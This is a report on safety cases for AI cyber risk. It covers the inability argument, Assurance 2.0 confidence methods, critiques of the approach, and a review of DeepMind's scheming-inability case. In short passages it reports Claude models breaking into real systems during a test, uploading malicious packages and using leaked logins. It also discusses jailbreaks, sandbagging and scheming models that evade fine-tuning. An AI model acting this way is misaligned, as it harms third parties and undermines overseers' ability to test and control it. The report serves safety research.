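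Such a case is harder to make. OpenAI reports that in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. AISI found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it had tested by late 2025, though some took far more effort to find than others.

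Anthropic uses both safeguards and restricted access. It releases Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, according to its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Claude Mythos 5, a sibling model, lacks Fable 5's classifiers and is available only by invitation, for defensive security work.

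The developer of an open model has neither option, because anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate hacking exercises. The developer of a model like that can no longer use the inability argument and has little to replace it with.

It still seems possible to argue inability for models about as capable as the best ones of late 2023. Many small models built for narrow jobs, such as transcription or translation, would probably qualify. Developers can also make a more limited inability claim about a stronger model. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" rather than "Critical", and the model's failures on Zero Energy support the claim that it can't break into a well-secured network alone, but they don't rule out that it could give a data analyst dangerous help.

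The developer of a middling model might instead argue that attackers gain nothing from it because they can already download a better one. The template is ambiguous about whether this argument is allowed, because its attackers have access to commercial AI models but its example of an unaided baseline allows only internet search. If the baseline included existing AI, the level of capability a model could have and still pass would rise with every new release. Each developer could then truthfully claim to add little risk while the total risk kept growing.

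### Harm without a human attacker

Every risk model in the template begins with a human attacker. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during practice exercises. A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a leaked login to enter a security company's database. No human attacker became more skilled, so under the template these incidents would count as no uplift.

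AISI had a similar incident, but it had given the models internet access deliberately. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that this was to give them the tools a real attacker would have. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, and by October it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring.

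This also creates a problem for C8.1. Testing the most capable models realistically, with internet access and without safeguards, can itself be dangerous. Cutting off the internet makes the test safer, but a low score is then weaker evidence of what an attacker with an ordinary connection could do.

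## How to judge the finished case, and what reviewers found

Even when a developer has filled in every level of the template, it gives a regulator little help in deciding whether to believe C1.1, because it treats each claim as either true or false. A developer might be nearly sure of a test result but only fairly sure that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues list this limitation among the problems for further research, and suggest giving each claim a probability and working out what the probabilities imply for the claims above it.

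Barrett and colleagues tried this in February 2025, using Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building safety cases and assessing confidence in them. The test was not fully independent, because Buhl and Hilton, who co-wrote the template, advised the team, and Bloomfield and Rushby commented on the work.

### Checking the logic and the doubts

Assurance 2.0 begins with a "positive case" for the system's safety. The reviewer checks that each claim follows from the claims beneath it and the side-claim. Evidence can't prove a claim this strictly, so the reviewer weighs the evidence by how much it should change a reasonable person's mind.

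In an invented example, a reviewer is 70% confident, before any testing, that a model can't help a data analyst break into a water company. The model then fails the exercises. An incapable model would fail them 95% of the time, but a capable one would also fail 40% of the time, because the evaluators didn't draw out its full ability. The reviewer's confidence should rise to about 85%. If the evaluators drew out more of that ability, so that a capable model failed only 5% of the time, the same result would raise confidence to about 98%. Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for the weight of evidence required, so practitioners have to choose one that suits the system and the harm it could do.

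The next step is the "negative case", in which people look for defeaters and try to settle them. If a defeater turns out to be right, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Until the defeater is settled, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above that one. Goemans and colleagues left D2.1 and D2.2 unanswered in the published template, so under this rule C2.2 and the template's conclusion, C1.1, are unsupported, however low the model's test scores are.

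Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who argues one side as well as possible and relies on a prosecutor to argue the other. They recommend that team members challenge the case first, then others in the company, and finally outsiders. In one example they cite, external reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident.

Some minor doubts will remain after all this. Someone has to assess the risk posed by each of these "residual doubts" and explicitly accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the evaluator then write a "sentencing statement" for the decision-maker, covering the doubts explored and the evidence that would disprove the case.

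### A panel of AI forecasters

Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold up. They had no access to human experts, so they built a panel from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave the copies roles such as economist, futurist and policy analyst. In each round, every copy gave a probability and then received a summary of the panel's answers. The process stopped when the answers were close together or after five rounds.

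The panel put seven of the defeaters at between 62% and 73%, with the highest figure for D8.2, that attackers may have better training examples than the evaluators. The exception was D8.3, a scheming model that evades fine-tuning, at 19%. These estimates are for the template as it stands, and Barrett and colleagues expected further work to remove or reduce most of the problems.

To check the method, they ran it on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had appeared after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened, even though the human forecasters had more recent information.

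This is still weak evidence for the defeater estimates. Metaculus questions have a closing date and a definite answer, whereas nobody can look up whether evaluators "may" choose biased tasks under pressure. The 50 experts were a single model playing different roles, so they presumably shared the same blind spots. Ten repeat runs gave similar results, but they would also do so if the model made the same mistake every time. The panel tended to avoid extreme probabilities on the Metaculus questions, which could explain why its estimates for seven quite different defeaters fell within 11 percentage points of each other. The 19% estimate for scheming is also dated, because it came from a model trained before developers reported that their models could sandbag undetected. Barrett and colleagues expected human experts to remain on such panels for now.

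### How small doubts add up

To see how uncertainty spreads through an argument, Barrett and colleagues took the seven-day shutdown plan they had invented for C2.2 and assigned a confidence to each part:

| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects a novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
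| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh component is a side-claim that the three steps follow each other without delay, with a confidence of 0.8. The product method multiplies everything together, and 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 is about 0.17, which they round to 0.2. The more cautious "sum of doubts" method adds up how far each of the seven figures falls short of 1. The total is 1.5, and subtracting it from 1 gives −0.5. A probability can't be negative, so the resulting confidence is 0.

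They also worked backwards from a required overall confidence of 95%. If all seven components have the same certainty p, then p⁷ = 0.95, so each must be about 99.3% certain. The sum of doubts gives almost the same figure, because it divides a total doubt of 5% among seven components.

Barrett and colleagues made up both the plan and the confidence values, so the 0.2 is not evidence about any real safety case. The 99.3% is more informative because it depends only on having seven components that must all hold. A full case would have many more components. With 20, each would have to be about 99.7% certain, and it is hard to imagine anyone being that sure executives would switch off a profitable model.

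Only the product method needs the claims to be independent, though Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume it. However the components are related, the chance that at least one fails can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances of failing, so the sum of doubts always gives a valid lower limit on overall confidence. The components here are probably related, because the same company, with the same budget, would do the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. If it does one well, it probably does the others well, which would make the true confidence higher than the product. But overall confidence can't exceed the confidence in the weakest component, which is 0.6, so the illustrative values are compatible with any overall confidence from 0 to 0.6.

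A more thorough case can also get a worse score. A developer who writes down an assumption that others leave unstated must multiply the score by one more number below 1. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to adjust the result by hand to compensate, but this brings back the subjective judgement that using numbers was supposed to limit. A better remedy, where possible, is to support a claim with two separate lines of argument. If each has a 20% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is only 4%.

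The numbers are more useful for comparisons. In the example, resolving the doubt about whether monitoring can detect new attacks in time would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the doubt about whether executives would obey the shutdown protocol would raise it only to 0.20. A team with limited time could use this to decide what to work on first, although the ranking is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers this way and warn against relying on the absolute figures, and Barrett and colleagues came to agree. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, only one of 19 safety practitioners viewed quantitative confidence methods positively, and 13 viewed them negatively.

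### The criticism from York

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York make the more basic criticism that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries but leave out much of the practice behind that record. They object, for example, that Goemans and colleagues support C2.2, the claim about novel attacks, directly with evidence, without an argument explaining why the evidence establishes the claim.

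Goemans and colleagues can defend their notation, since attaching evidence directly to a claim is a standard step in CAE, and Barrett and colleagues list it alongside decomposition and substitution. But the York authors are right that some reasoning is missing. Even with the monitoring and both protocols in place, a new kind of attack could do enormous damage before anyone reacted, so these measures don't establish that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks".

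Barrett and colleagues wrote sub-claims for C2.2 that show how a developer could fill this gap. Writing down time limits and side-claims allowed them to identify specific places where the plan might fail. Their version suggests that the problem is an unfinished branch of the argument rather than a flaw in the method, though it doesn't make C2.2 true.

The York authors' other main criticism is that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash when tested. For an AI model, such decisions might include filtering dangerous material out of its training data, or considering the risks of a new design before building it. The safety case would record these decisions. They sketch an example argument about deceptive models and about chemical, biological, radiological and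 nuclear weapons, with separate branches for development, deployment and post-deployment.

Goemans and colleagues limited their proof of concept to deployment decisions from the start. Four of them, Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving, published a broader AISI paper in 2025 that discusses steps during development. The York authors find this discussion thin. They also read the paper as implying that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems, but they think such arguments matter more as systems become more capable.

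This criticism has less force against an inability argument than against most others, because if tests could prove that a model can't hack, how it was developed would hardly matter. But real tests leave some doubt, and development records can help assess it. For example, a low score is less believable if the developer trained the model on thousands of working exploits. Tests of a model also can't show whether its developer would take it offline.

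### Should companies write safety cases at all?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks companies should focus on risk reports instead of safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he proposes that they publish the available evidence for and against catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. Outside experts with no financial stake would review the report and check what the company had redacted. The report wouldn't have to include a conclusion about how large the risk is.

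His main worry is that writing a safety case will distort the writers' thinking and make them less likely to look for evidence of danger. He expects this because their job is to argue that a model is safe, in a company that wants to look good and very likely wouldn't stop if they failed.

Greenblatt also sets out the best reply to his own proposal, which is that the burden of proof should be on the developer and evidence about new AI systems will often be sparse. If companies have to make a safety case, sparse evidence means they can't show the model is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause. The same evidence in a risk report may lead to the conclusion that nobody has shown the model is dangerous, and that sounds like a reason to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects companies to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would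 stop a release. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where others could criticise it.

Barrett and colleagues share much of this diagnosis, since they describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, but their remedy is to appoint people to attack the case. The York researchers reply that Greenblatt is describing bad safety cases, written as paperwork to justify a decision already made, and that a good one collects evidence of risk throughout development. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't answer his prediction about what AI companies will produce.

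Even if Greenblatt is right, the template at least makes a bad argument easier to spot, though people may not act on what they find.

### Uptake in policy and industry

Policymakers have mostly picked up the general idea of a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, both prominent 2025 documents, define safety cases using the broader papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. None of this is evidence that a government or company has adopted the cyber template, and it is unclear whether any developer has filled it in for a real model.

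Companies' frontier safety frameworks leave undecided much of what a developer would need to fill in the template. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, a judgement that C1.1 takes as given. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which C2.2 depends on.

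Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, use the template as an example of CAE and credit it with making tests of a model's abilities central to the argument. They also find that existing templates, including this one, cover a limited range of claims, arguments and evidence, and they offer a larger library of their own.

Writing a case for a real model may also change what goes into it. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about misalignment rather than hacking, Anthropic's Sam Bowman says his team had prepared detailed cases for hypothetical future models. The team's focus changed "quite dramatically" when it had to work with the security measures and evidence that existed for current models.

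### An outside review of a real inability case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for a real model, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It tested for both and concluded that the model lacked what it would need. Mary Phuong, the first author of DeepMind's case, had given feedback on the cyber template.

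In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. They praised its clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but struggled to establish what it covered. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the case or said whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. The case was for "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which may have been harsher than DeepMind intended.

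The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers cited two accidents in which ordinary controls let through a single harmful change that nobody had tried to hide. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm.

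The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. This finding is the most relevant to the cyber template, because a cyber case has to make the same inference, from C7.1, about a score, to C3.1, about what an attacker could do. The reviewers also found no proof that the model hadn't sandbagged, and no explanation of why the defeaters DeepMind had identified were acceptable risks. They concluded that tests alone can't justify a high-stakes deployment of a model whose inner workings are opaque, and that the developer also has to provide evidence about its processes and organisation, much as the York authors argue.

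The faults the reviewers list are not equally serious. They criticize DeepMind because part of the argument takes the form "the model lacks this ability or that one", which breaks their rules for CAE but is good logic. Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped create Assurance 2.0, so it isn't surprising that the review holds DeepMind to that framework's conventions. The reviewers attribute the shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

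One of their concerns is that awareness of its situation makes a model more useful, so DeepMind will be working to increase the ability that its safety case is meant to rule out. The same concern applies to hacking, because customers want models that can find and fix flaws in their code. An inability case therefore needs to state what new result would make it invalid.

Two of the reviewers also tried weighing the evidence numerically. They found the exercise helpful for thinking but the results "not directly useful", and the team reported its judgements in words. The review took six people about a day a week for three months, with little input from DeepMind. It came out in April 2026, the year after DeepMind published the case. A regulator who wanted this much scrutiny before a model's release would probably have to start while the developer was still building the model.
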